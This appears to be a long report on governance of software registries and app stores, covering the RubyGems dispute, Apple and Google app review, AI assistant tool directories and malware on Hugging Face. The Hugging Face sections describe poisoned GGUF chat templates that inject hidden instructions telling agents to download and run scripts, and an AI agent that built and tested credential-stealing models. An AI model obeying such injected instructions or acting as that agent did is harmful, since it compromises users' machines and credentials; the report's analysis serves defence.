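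Ruby Central treated it as a security incident. Its *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event* (2025) examined what Arko had done with the account and, according to Brockmeier, found no evidence of a compromise. In an update the next day, Ruby Central admitted a "procedural lapse" and said it had changed all its credentials. In March 2026, it disclosed that an independent audit had been inconclusive because important logs no longer existed. Arko denies taking or damaging anything, and no published evidence contradicts him, but without those logs the audit could not clear him either.

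The episode weakens Ruby Central's case more than Arko's. Ruby Central had locked out some of the project's most active contributors, citing security, but left a former contractor with root access for 12 days. Those it removed included the people who knew where all the credentials were. It had no checklist for such departures, and nobody had begun to write instructions for running the service until that July.

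### A rival server and a new home for the code

In early October, Emde announced gem.coop, a server run by six of the former maintainers. It copies every gem from RubyGems.org in real time, and a project can switch to it by changing one line in a configuration file. The server now lets people publish gems under their own namespaces, and it is testing a cooldown that hides new releases for 48 hours.

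A rival like gem.coop gives users another place to download gems, but it doesn't make them fully independent of Ruby Central. Most of the gems it offers are still published through RubyGems.org, where Ruby Central decides who may publish. A mirror can copy public gems but not their publishers' passwords and keys, so to replace RubyGems.org, gem.coop would have to persuade publishers to move as well.

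On 17 October 2025 the Ruby core team, which develops the language, took over the code of RubyGems and Bundler. LWN (2025) reported that Yukihiro Matsumoto, the creator of Ruby, announced this as a way to provide stability. Ruby Central kept the registry and said it would share management of the clients. Emde, Rodríguez and Arko told Brockmeier that nobody had consulted them. Arko also argued that Ruby Central could hardly have needed the code for legal reasons if it could give the code away a month later. Gooding (2025) reported in *Ruby Core Team Assumes Stewardship of RubyGems and Bundler* that the former maintainers still offered to step back and transfer their rights to Matsumoto.

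| | Before September 2025 | After the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Ruby Central paid for it and the maintainers operated it | Ruby Central, with mostly new operators |
| Client source code | The maintainers | The Ruby core team, with Ruby Central sharing in its management |
| Names | Ruby Central owned rubygems.org; Arko says he owned "Bundler" | Ruby Central still owns rubygems.org; the claim to "Bundler" was unresolved in July 2026 |
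| GitHub administrator accounts | Arko, Giddins, Emde, Shibata and Colby Swandale | By late September 2025: Haught, a Ruby Central board member, Shibata and Swandale |

The code has fared reasonably well. *What's New in RubyGems/Bundler 4.1* (Shibata, 2026) describes a November release that can keep publishers' keys in the operating system's protected store instead of in plain text files. The release also extended cooldowns to the `gem` command.

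In April 2026 Ruby Central's board announced that it had parted with its executive director and finance chief, and wrote of "real financial jeopardy". Board members took on the work themselves and invited the former maintainers to return. In *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy*, Arko (2026) wrote that six of the registry's seven operators had gone. He also wrote that Ruby Central had reported him to the FBI and was still threatening to sue him. He said it would drop the threat only if he gave up his claims to the Bundler name and to back pay. At the end of July he had been waiting 30 days for a reply to his latest offer.

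### The rules that were missing

A charter could have named an owner for each of the four things and specified who would settle disagreements between the owners. It would have settled whether an employee of Ruby Central was entitled to an administrator account, the question that broke the truce. Writing it would also have exposed the real problem early, because anyone assigning the code to one body and the servers to another would have noticed that a single GitHub account controlled both.

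Rules for removing administrators would need to treat employment by the operator separately from membership in the code project. Someone who stops working for the operator should lose access to the servers and every shared password that day. Removing that person from the code project should require a stated reason, notice and a vote. In an emergency the operator could suspend an account at once, but the suspension should lapse after a week or two unless a body named in advance extends it. Emde's draft included a vote but left existing administrators in charge of it. Ruby Central has since written procedures for departures, which should at least prevent another forgotten root password.

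Ruby Central has changed most in how it limits sponsors. In June 2026 it adopted bylaws that restrict how many people from one company can take part in its governance and set clearer expectations about conflicts of interest. But it also needs companies more than before. Members of its new funding programme, the Ruby Alliance, supply money and engineers, and their developers help set priorities. Shopify joined in 2026, and Tagwerker (2026), in *Rails World '26*, mentions a Shopify developer who is a maintainer of RubyGems.org. Arko notes that two other members, Gusto and Thoughtbot, each employ one of the five directors, which a cap on seats per company would allow. Ruby Central could address this by publishing the conditions attached to each sponsorship, refusing any that concern named individuals, and keeping directors out of votes that affect their employers' money.

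The new bylaws also cover board vacancies and what happens to Ruby Central's assets in more detail. A succession plan would also have to name who would receive the domain, the database and the root credentials if Ruby Central ran out of money, and give that successor up-to-date instructions and some practice in using them. Most of the people who learned to run RubyGems.org by doing it now work on gem.coop, and their former employer is threatening to sue one of them.

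## App stores run by Apple, Google and AI companies

Apple clearly controls its App Store, whereas two groups fought over control of RubyGems. Apple decides which apps get in, takes up to 30% of many digital sales, and offers its own music, maps and other apps alongside those of its rivals. Google is in a similar position with Google Play, although Android users can also install apps from elsewhere. Both companies review every app before listing it, which is much stricter than anything Hugging Face or PyPI does. OpenAI and Anthropic have since adopted similar arrangements for the tools their assistants use.

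### Review, rejection and appeal

A developer who wants to publish an iPhone app joins Apple's developer programme and uploads the app. Software and human reviewers check it against Apple's guidelines, which cover safety, performance, business, design and law. If Apple rejects the app, it names the guideline behind the decision, and the developer can fix the app, dispute the decision with the reviewers or appeal to Apple's App Review Board. Every update goes through the same process.

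According to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, developers made 9,100,620 submissions in 2025, about 175,000 a week. Apple rejected 2,093,244 of them (23%). MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) splits the rejections into over 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates. Many rejections are requests for fixes, and Apple approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them.

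Most rejections have little to do with dangerous apps. In about 65% of rejections, Apple cited its performance rules, which cover problems such as crashes, unfinished features and inaccurate descriptions. It cited its safety rules in only 7%, but that figure understates the security work because Apple puts its privacy rules under the legal heading.

Apple also removed 166,899 apps that were already in the store. It attributed nearly 98% of these removals to fraud (90,608) or a clean-up of outdated apps (72,271). Developers appealed against 26,305 removals, and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6% of the number of appeals.

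Apple explains the low figure by saying that most of the appeals concern apps it removed for fraud or illegality. That is plausible, since a scammer loses nothing by appealing. But Apple judges the appeals itself, so we can't tell from the figure whether an honest developer would get a fair hearing. Apple publishes the numbers only because it agreed to do so when it settled a lawsuit with developers in 2021 (MacRumors, *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data*, 2025).

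European law gives developers there another route, a complaint system that Apple also runs. Few developers use it. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* lists 48 complaints in the year to July 2025. Apple processed them in just under four days on average.

Google runs more than 10,000 checks on each app and repeats them after publication. It reported that in 2025 it kept over 1.75 million apps off Google Play for breaking its policies, down from 2.36 million the year before, and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. According to Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps*, Google attributes the drop to better defences, which it says now deter people from submitting such apps. But weaker detection would also lower the count, and the count doesn't show how many apps Google blocked by mistake.

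When Apple or Google removes an app from its store, copies already on people's phones usually keep working, but both companies can also stop them from working. Apple can revoke the certificate that an iPhone needs in order to run an app, and in 2019 it disabled Facebook's internal apps this way after Facebook misused the certificate. Google remotely deleted malicious apps from users' phones in 2011, and its Play Protect service can now disable harmful apps even if they came from outside Google Play. An operator with this power can contain malware much better than npm or Hugging Face, which cannot disable a copy once someone has downloaded it, but it could also take away an app that its users want to keep.

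### ICEBlock

ICEBlock was an iPhone app for reporting sightings of agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Users tapped a map to mark where agents were, and people nearby received an alert. Apple reviewed and approved it, and it was in the App Store by April 2025.

The app had about 20,000 users when CNN reported on it on 30 June, according to the *Amended Complaint* (2026) that lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, filed for the app's developer, Joshua Aaron. After CNN's report, the app became one of the most downloaded in the store. Senior officials said it invited violence, and Attorney General Pam Bondi warned Aaron to "watch out". In September a gunman attacked an ICE office in Dallas, and two detainees died.

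On 2 October Bondi demanded that Apple remove the app, which more than a million people had signed up for by then. Apple removed it the same day. In a public statement carried by TribLive, Apple cited information from law enforcement about "safety risks". Apple also removed several similar apps. Google removed some from its own store, but said the Justice Department had not asked it to.

Apple's explanations are hard to reconcile. Apple told Aaron, according to Police1, that the app gave out officers' locations, which people could use to harm them. But the rule it cited to developers, guideline 1.1.1, covers "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content". In a letter to Apple's chief executive, the Democratic congressman Jamie Raskin (2026) pointed out that this rule has little to do with a map of officers' locations. He added that Apple Maps and Waze let drivers report police, and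 that no user had complained to Apple about risks to agents from the apps it removed. All but one of the developers kept appealing, without success.

Apple could reasonably have reviewed ICEBlock again after the Dallas shooting. In December 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) told the company that the gunman had used the app to track agents. Raskin says there is no evidence for this. *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Apple told Raskin in July 2026 that the shooting and concerns about agents' safety, including concerns from the administration, had prompted the removals. In September, Raskin asked for an independent review.

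The safety argument is weakest for Eyes Up, one of the other apps that Apple removed. People used it to share videos of ICE operations, so it served more as an archive than as a way to warn people. Apple removed it as "mean-spirited" too. It had closely examined and approved the app only a month earlier, according to *Rosado et al v. Bondi et al*, a case page from FIRE, the free-speech group that sued on behalf of the app's creator.

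In April 2026 the federal judge in the developer's lawsuit, Jorge Alonso, found that officials had probably broken the law by pressing Apple and Facebook to remove lawful speech. The Miami Herald quotes him as calling their statements "thinly veiled threats". On 12 November the government agreed to a permanent injunction, according to FIRE's *VICTORY*. The injunction stops officials from pressing Apple to suppress Eyes Up, but Apple was not a defendant and does not have to restore the app.

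The affair also exposed a gap in Apple's published figures. Apple lists 2,045 removals in 2025 following government demands. Russia accounted for 1,213 of them, up from 171 the year before. The United States accounted for 39, all of them apps from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, which a federal law had temporarily barred from the store. ICEBlock is not in the count, although the attorney general took credit on television for demanding its removal. Apple seems to have recorded it as a breach of its own guidelines, so the figures show no American app removed that year at the demand of US officials.

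### Grok, X and apps that undress people

Three months after the ICEBlock removal, Apple and Google faced the opposite complaint, that they had failed to remove apps. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less. Some of the images showed children. xAI made Grok and owned X, and both had apps in the two stores.

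On 9 January 2026, Democratic senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove both apps until X fixed the problem. They pointed out how quickly the companies had acted against ICEBlock. A few days later, a coalition of women's and technology groups made the same demand. Both stores already had rules against sexual exploitation, and Apple also requires apps with user-generated content to filter objectionable material.

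Neither company removed either app in the following weeks, and neither gave a public explanation at the time. X limited image generation to paying subscribers on the day of the senators' letter. Less than a week later, it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothes. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation.

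Apple and Google had a case for leaving X in their stores, because hundreds of millions of people use it for other purposes and its owner could fix the fault without taking the network away from them. That argument is much weaker for the separate Grok app, and it doesn't explain Apple and Google's silence. If either company had given xAI a public deadline, users could have judged whether it held a powerful company to the same rules as a lone developer.

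Apple and Google did act against smaller apps, but only after outsiders found them. In January the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could make a clothed woman appear naked or nearly naked. Apple said it had removed 28 apps, and Google said it had suspended several. All the apps had passed review, where this use is easy to miss because an app that swaps faces or changes outfits may look harmless until somebody uploads a photograph of a real person and asks the app to undress them. Model hubs have the same difficulty with image models.

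### What competition law has changed

Courts and regulators have mostly gone after Apple's and Google's commercial terms, but some of their remedies also affect who can publish.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act has gone furthest in regulating app stores. Since March 2024 it has required Apple and Google to allow rival app stores on their phones, let developers tell users about cheaper offers elsewhere, and give businesses fair terms of access to their stores. Apple and Google may not rank their own products more favourably than other companies'. They can still take security measures, but only if these are strictly necessary and proportionate.

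Apple responded by letting iPhone users in the EU install other marketplaces. Every app in those marketplaces still needs Apple's approval through notarisation, a narrower review that checks for malware, fraud and serious faults but does not judge an app's content or business model. Apple can therefore still block apps outside its own store. In 2025 it withdrew approval from iTorrent, a file-sharing app distributed through the rival store AltStore PAL, citing sanctions rules.

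In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting what developers could tell users about offers outside the App Store. Apple challenged the fine in court that July. The Commission had preliminarily found in March that Google Play broke the same rule.

In the United States, the main case began in August 2020, when Epic Games added its own payment system to the game Fortnite. Apple removed the game, and Epic sued. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected most of Epic's claims, including the claim that Apple was an illegal monopolist, but ordered Apple to let developers direct users to other ways to pay. Apple began allowing this in January 2024 but charged a commission of up to 27% on those outside purchases, which left developers little reason to offer them.

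The judge found Apple in contempt in April 2025 and barred it from charging anything on such purchases. Fortnite returned to the US store the next month. In December 2025 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but thought a total ban on fees went too far, and sent the question of a fair fee back to her. *Epic v. Apple* made it easier for developers to earn money outside Apple's payment system, but it did not let them distribute apps on American iPhones without Apple's approval, so it would not have helped ICEBlock.

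Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Apple and Google "strategic market status" in their mobile platforms in October 2025. This status lets the regulator set binding rules for them for five years, and it doesn't imply wrongdoing. The regulator started with commitments, which it put forward in February 2026. Under these, both companies would review and rank apps fairly and not misuse what they learn about rivals' apps during review. The regulator said it could impose formal requirements if they fell short. The commitments address app review more directly than *Epic v. Apple* does, but their effect depends a good deal on how closely the regulator checks compliance.

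### The assistants' own stores

OpenAI has tried three kinds of store for ChatGPT, starting with one for plugins. To pass review, developers had to describe their plugins accurately and could not use them to get around OpenAI's safety systems. Users could browse lists of popular and new plugins. OpenAI also made two plugins itself, a web browser and a tool for running code. When it closed the plugin system in 2024, it removed other developers' plugins from ChatGPT but kept browsing and running code as built-in features.

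OpenAI opened the GPT Store in January 2024. A GPT is a version of ChatGPT customised with instructions, files or connections to other services. To list one, builders had to verify their name or website and follow OpenAI's policies, which barred, for example, GPTs devoted to romantic companionship. They didn't need programming skills. OpenAI used both automated and human review, featured some GPTs and ranked others by popularity within categories.

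Users had made more than three million GPTs by the time OpenAI's GPT Store opened, though many were private. Romantic companions appeared in the store within days, although OpenAI had banned them. In March 2024 the news site TechCrunch found the store full of spam, impersonations and GPTs that offered to help students cheat. Publishing a GPT took almost no effort, so OpenAI had far more to review and evidently could not keep up.

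OpenAI was more selective with its next attempt. It introduced apps inside ChatGPT in October 2025 and began taking submissions for a public directory that December. The apps use the Model Context Protocol, so they are in effect MCP servers with a visual interface. Under the launch rules, developers had to verify their identity, publish a privacy policy, supply a test account and mark any tool that could change or delete data. OpenAI told rejected developers why, and they could submit again. But it reserved the right to remove any app for any reason and without notice.

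Anthropic's directory of connectors, which link its assistant Claude to outside services, opened in July 2025 with similar conditions. Anthropic required secure sign-in, accurate descriptions and working examples. It barred connectors from moving money or interfering with Claude's use of other connectors. It too kept the final say over what to list and remove. Neither company offered publishers an appeal to anyone outside the company.

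An iPhone user who searches for a taxi app sees a list and can scroll past the first result, but a ChatGPT user who asks for a taxi may see only the app that the model suggests. OpenAI said it might promote apps that met higher standards of design and usefulness, and it forbade developers to write descriptions that nudged the model to prefer their app. That rule makes sense, because otherwise every taxi company would describe itself to the model as the best. But an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether OpenAI had favoured a partner or the model had made an odd choice.

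Reviewing connectors before listing them also protects users less than reviewing phone apps does. Apple's reviewers examine a particular version of an app, and the developer must submit any new version. A connector usually runs on its publisher's own server, so the publisher can change what it does after approval without sending Anthropic or OpenAI a new file to inspect.

### Whether the security is worth the cost

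Apple's best evidence for strict review is probably the Mac, which lets people install software from anywhere. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, testified in the Epic trial that the Mac had more malware than Apple found acceptable. Open registries have the same problem. Apple's reviewers also see each update before users do, whereas the infected version of keyv went straight from a stolen account to the public.

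It is hard to say how much of the iPhone's safety comes from app review. The operating system isolates apps from one another and makes them ask before using the camera or the user's location, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Emails from the Epic trial showed that Eric Friedman, who worked on fraud at Apple, had compared App Review to bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight. Apple has had years to improve review since then, but scams still get through.

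The companies have also borne little of the cost when app review fails. In September 2026 a judge dismissed a suit that accused Google of advertising its store as safe while it carried many cryptocurrency scams, although Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* notes that the plaintiffs may amend their claims. The next month Apple asked a court to throw out a similar case, arguing that the suit sought to hold the company liable for criminals' actions, according to Law360's *Apple Wants Fake Crypto Wallet Apps Suit Tossed*.

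There is good evidence that operators have favoured their own products. In 2019 the New York Times found that Apple's apps had come first in App Store searches for more than 700 terms, sometimes ahead of more popular or more relevant rivals. Apple denied any bias but had changed its search system that summer so that fewer of its own apps appeared at the top. In 2024 the European Commission fined Apple, which sells its own music service, €1.8 billion for stopping rival services such as Spotify from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere.

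There is less evidence about AI apps. In August 2025 xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging among other things that Apple favoured ChatGPT in its store and suppressed Grok. Apple denied it. DeepSeek's chatbot had topped Apple's US chart of free apps in January 2025, when Apple was already OpenAI's partner, so the partnership did not stop every rival from reaching the top.

Political pressure is the hardest of these problems to solve with better review. ICEBlock passed review, and a better reviewer would presumably have passed it too. Its removal was effective because Apple alone could cut off nearly all new users. Android users can get apps elsewhere, as can iPhone users in the EU, subject to Apple's notarisation. Claude and ChatGPT users can also connect some tools by entering a web address instead of going through the directory. If OpenAI or Anthropic closed that route for security reasons,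 they would gain some protection against careless users and malicious servers, but officials who wanted a tool removed would have much more reason to pressure them.

An operator can separate its checks for malware, fraud and false descriptions from its choices about what to carry in its own store, as Apple partly does in Europe. It can apply the checks to everything and block whatever fails, wherever people get it. It can be as selective as it likes about its own store, provided that people can still get rejected tools elsewhere. It should also publish every government request that leads to a removal, including informal ones, rather than give "mean-spirited content" as the reason.

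## Malware in models on Hugging Face

Unlike Apple, Hugging Face publishes models before scanning them, so an attacker can usually get a harmful model onto the site. The damage then depends on who notices the model and how quickly Hugging Face responds.

### Where a model can carry harm

Pickle, the Python format that can run an attacker's code when a file is opened, is still common. It is the default format for weights in PyTorch, a popular library for building models. Keras, another such library, has a similar weakness because its models can include layers with custom code, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's default setting has blocked ordinary pickle attacks, but people who use an older version or change the setting don't have that protection.

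Some publishers ship Python code with their models, which is another risk. If the user has allowed it, the loading library runs this code before reading any weights, so malicious code works even if the model has no weights.

A newer risk comes with GGUF, a file format for running language models on one's own computer with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. GGUF files usually hold compressed models, which are 50–75% smaller than the originals according to Pillar Security, a company that studies attacks on AI systems. A GGUF file also contains everything else needed to run the model, including a chat template, which is a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads, for example by marking which words came from the user.

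An attacker can write a template that adds instructions to that text, and the user won't see them in the chat window. Most programs run templates in a restricted environment, so the template can't access the user's files directly. But the added instructions can make the model recommend a harmful command to the user, or make an AI agent run the command itself. Users can protect themselves by supplying a template they trust, which both llama.cpp and Ollama allow.

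Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to replace pickle. A safetensors file holds only the weights and a description of how they are laid out, so opening it doesn't run any code. The loader also rejects a file if the weights do not fill it exactly, which stops anyone from adding a program at the end. GGUF loaders, by contrast, ignore extra data. Safetensors doesn't protect the other files in a repository.

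| Where the harm is | When it takes effect | Does safetensors prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Code in a pickle file | When the file opens | Yes |
| A program hidden after the weights in a GGUF file | When someone runs a command that extracts it | Yes |
| Python code shipped with the model | When the user loads the model and allows custom code | No |
| Instructions in a chat template | When the user writes to the model | No |
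| A separate script in the repository | When the user runs it | No |
| Weights trained to misbehave | When the model answers | No |

### The first findings

In early 2024 the software-security company JFrog found about 100 models on Hugging Face that took hidden, unwanted actions when a user loaded them. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, 95% were PyTorch models and the rest were Keras models. About 20% opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the user's machine.

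Most of these models were probably harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users. JFrog considered only 10 of them truly malicious, according to HITB's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024). But Hugging Face had detected none of the 100, and its scanners could not have identified which authors meant well.

A year later, researchers at ReversingLabs, another security company, found two pickle models that opened reverse shells. Both had got past Hugging Face's pickle scanner, according to PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face*, which dates the discovery to February 2025.

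In March 2026 someone uploaded a fake copy of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It contained no weights, only 10.2 kilobytes of pickle data that opened a reverse shell. A real Qwen2 model takes up about a gigabyte or more, so the size alone showed that this one was fake. Yet it stayed up for three days and was downloaded 108 times. When its discoverers checked, every scanner on the site had either found no issue or not yet scanned it, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026).

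Another fake drew far more attention that May, reaching the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attackers had probably inflated both numbers. A publisher calling itself Open-OSS had copied the model card of OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word and added a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains how users can check whether they ran the script.

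The fake Privacy Filter worked because Hugging Face let a stranger use a plausible name and ranked the result highly. It didn't exploit any file format. Users could have seen from the namespace that OpenAI hadn't published it, but its place at the top of the list made them less likely to check.

### Five models in November 2026

On 26 November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reported five malicious GGUF models from two accounts.

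Hugging Face had 226,310 GGUF repositories with 2.56 petabytes of weights, but Düzgün kept the scan manageable by reading only the beginning and end of each file, according to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026). Düzgün's software then examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. A manual review removed researchers' samples and security tests, leaving five repositories. If an outsider could do this, Hugging Face could probably do it regularly.

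Someone using the name Mir2k published two of the five files. Both contained a hidden Windows program that gave an attacker remote control of the computer, stole passwords saved in the browser and mined cryptocurrency. Mir2k uploaded the files with normal templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on 26 November. From then on, the model began every answer with a command. If a user copied and ran the command, it extracted and started the program.

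The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. When a user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so what it did isn't publicly known.

The publishers advertised all five as uncensored or "abliterated", meaning someone had altered them to stop refusing harmful requests. Most such models carry no malware, though people can still use them to do harm. The original developers rarely publish these versions, as KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out, so users also have to trust whoever made the changes.

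The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, up from 1,502 the day before. Düzgün's title calls these downloads victims, but the article explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), loading the files did nothing by itself. The user had to run the command or let an agent run one, and anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November had the hidden program without the template that triggered it. The number of infected computers is unknown and probably far below 2,428.

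### An AI agent as publisher

Two days before Düzgün's scan, JFrog caught an AI agent publishing malicious models. JFrog was highly confident that the agent was ARTEX, a system built for attacking computers, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The most detailed retelling is ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

The agent's first model was disguised as a version of Meta's Llama 3.2. It carried harmful code in its Python files, two pickle files and its chat template. The code collected passwords and access keys from the machine that loaded it and saved them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The test worked and exposed the agent's OpenAI key, database password and list of tasks.

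Five hours later the same account, under a different name, published a second model with no weights. A scanner that looked only at weights files had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. Two were finished models, nine were tests, and two were for stolen data. JFrog found no sign that the code had reached a real victim, and it could not identify the person directing the agent.

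The response was quick, but the case suggests that takedowns may become less effective. A person used to need some time to prepare a convincing malicious model. An agent that can build and test one, then return with another the same afternoon, can keep moderators busy with very little effort from the attacker.

Attackers also use Hugging Face without putting anything in a model. On 1 December JFrog reported 3,501 fake pages for game cheats on Spaces, where people usually host demos of AI apps. The pages sent visitors to 1,559 GitHub repositories. One of these led to a password stealer, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026). The pages belonged to 175 accounts, most of them created in 2025 and some apparently hijacked, so a minimum account age like ClawHub's would have done little to stop them. Attackers can also use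 an upload to target Hugging Face itself. In July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that attackers had used a malicious dataset to get into the company's internal systems, though Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered public models.

### Who scans the files

Hugging Face relies on several outside companies to scan for malware. Cisco supplies an updated version of ClamAV, an open-source antivirus engine, which checks public files. Hugging Face built its pickle scanner, Picklescan, with Microsoft. Protect AI, which sells security software for machine learning, joined in October 2024 and had scanned four million models when it published *4M Models Scanned*. JFrog also scans model files. Hugging Face compares files in over 2.2 million model and dataset repositories with VirusTotal's large database of known malware, according to Carreira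 and Quintero's *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*.

Visitors can see the scanners' results beside each file. This lets users compare several verdicts and exposes companies that miss something obvious. It may also make users too confident, because a file can have no warning either because the scanners checked it and found nothing or because they never looked at the dangerous part.

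Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that none of the antivirus engines or pickle scanners Düzgün tried flagged the five models. This is not very surprising, because a GGUF file contains no pickle, an antivirus engine mainly recognises programs it has seen before, and a sentence in a chat template is not a program. KIberblick adds that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files below a certain size, which many language models exceed. Another scanner of the same kind would probably have missed the five models too.

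Pillar Security described poisoned GGUF templates in July 2025, so Hugging Face and its partners had 16 months to prepare for them before November 2026. Until then, researchers had demonstrated such attacks only on test models, and nobody could be sure that criminals would use them.

### Why a scanner raises so many false alarms

A stricter scanner would have caught more, but malware is so rare on Hugging Face that even an accurate scanner would mostly flag clean repositories. Five malicious repositories out of 226,310 is about one in 45,000. A scanner that caught all five but wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones would raise about 2,260 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 450 would be real.

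The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where s is the scanner's sensitivity, p is the share of repositories that are malicious and f is the share of clean repositories that it flags. Here s is 1, p is 0.000022 and f is 0.01, which gives about 0.0022, or 0.22%. The scanner already catches everything, so the only way to improve this result is to reduce f.

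A false-alarm rate of 1% is realistic. *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a scanner that correctly classified 99% of safe files and caught every malicious one. The company made the malicious files by adding harmful code to clean ones, so real attackers might evade the scanner more often. The test covered pickle files but not GGUF files.

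Scanners can be improved to raise fewer false alarms. When JFrog announced its partnership with Hugging Face, it acknowledged that Hugging Face's existing checks produced many false positives, and The Next Web (2026) reported that JFrog's integration had eliminated 96% of them. If a similar improvement cut the 1% false-positive rate in this example to 0.04%, there would be about 90 false alarms for the five real cases, few enough for one person to check in a day or two.

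One scan detected five malicious repositories, but the true number could be higher. Düzgün searched for poisoned templates and hidden data, and would have missed a model with malicious weights. The scan also could not count models that Hugging Face had already removed. But even with 50 malicious repositories, only about 2% of the alarms in the original example would be real.

This is a strong argument against deleting everything a scanner flags, but a weaker one against scanning. Checking 2,260 alarms at five minutes each would take one person about five weeks, which a company of Hugging Face's size could manage once. Keeping up with thousands of new models a day would be harder, and a scanner that flagged 1% of all 3.27 million repositories would raise nearly 33,000 alarms.

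Some checks avoid most of this problem because they don't require guessing what a publisher intended. Local Model Watch reports that Düzgün wants hubs and loading programs to reject GGUF files with unnecessary data after the weights, much as safetensors loaders already do. That check would have stopped both Mir2k models, but not the three from timdedid, whose harmful content was entirely in the template. Hugging Face could also compare the template in a compressed model with the original developer's and show users any difference. People do edit templates for good reasons, so a difference should prompt a closer look, not automatic removal.

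### Warnings and removals

An attacker can ignore Hugging Face's advice to delete an unsafe file. In May 2026 the researcher Hala Ali found a model that ran commands and contacted outside servers when she loaded it in a controlled test. According to Ali's *Malicious ML Model Report* (2026), Hugging Face had already flagged the model as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

Hugging Face has reason to be cautious about deleting files, since its documentation notes that code inside model weights "is not always malicious". Users can also report harmless files by mistake. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a discussion on the site, a user reported a 44-byte file as possible malware, then apologised when its author explained that it was a labelled demonstration of a bug in llama.cpp. Deleting the file because of that report would have punished someone for helping to fix a security fault.

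A quarantine like PyPI's would suit these cases better than a warning. To keep the number of blocked models manageable, Hugging Face could quarantine only files that at least two scanners flagged or a trusted researcher reported.

Hugging Face acts quickly once it knows about a serious case. The five GGUF models were still online when Düzgün published the findings on 27 November, but by the next day Hugging Face had disabled them all for breaking its content policy. Faisal reports 2,807 downloads by then, 379 more than Düzgün had counted. Some of the extra downloads were probably by researchers who had read about the malware and wanted to study it.

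### The copy on Ollama

timdedid had also published models on Ollama, which is both a program for running models and a registry from which users download them. On 29 November, when all five repositories on Hugging Face were already disabled, KIberblick found that timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber was still available from Ollama, with 173 downloads.

KIberblick identified the model without downloading it. Ollama publishes a fingerprint of each model file, calculated from the file's contents, and this one matched the fingerprint of a malicious file in Düzgün's report. Ollama could have made the same comparison as soon as the report came out. The account name was also the same on both sites, so a search for "timdedid" would have found the model too.

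Hugging Face can't remove files from Ollama, and it shouldn't be able to. But when it disables a model for malware, it could send other hubs the file's fingerprint, the account name and the reason, so that each hub could search its own files and decide what to do. Fingerprint matching would have been enough in this case. It almost never produces false alarms, but it finds only exact copies, so an attacker could evade it by altering the file.

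## Removing models built for harmful use from Hugging Face and Civitai

Malware harms the person who downloads it, but a model can also harm people who never use it. A model that makes fake nude pictures does what its user wants, so the user has no reason to report it, and a malware scanner won't flag the file. Someone at the hub has to decide whether to host it. Hugging Face and Civitai, a hub for image and video generators that opened in late 2022, often face that decision.

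### Why a model is hard to judge

Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, argue that a model is both content and an open-ended tool. It is content because users can extract some of its training data. GPT-J, an open language model, has memorised at least 1% of its training data. If a model readily reproduces an illegal picture, a hub that hosts the model is in much the same position as one that hosts a compressed file of the picture. A model can also produce things that were not in its training data, such as a real person's voice saying new words.

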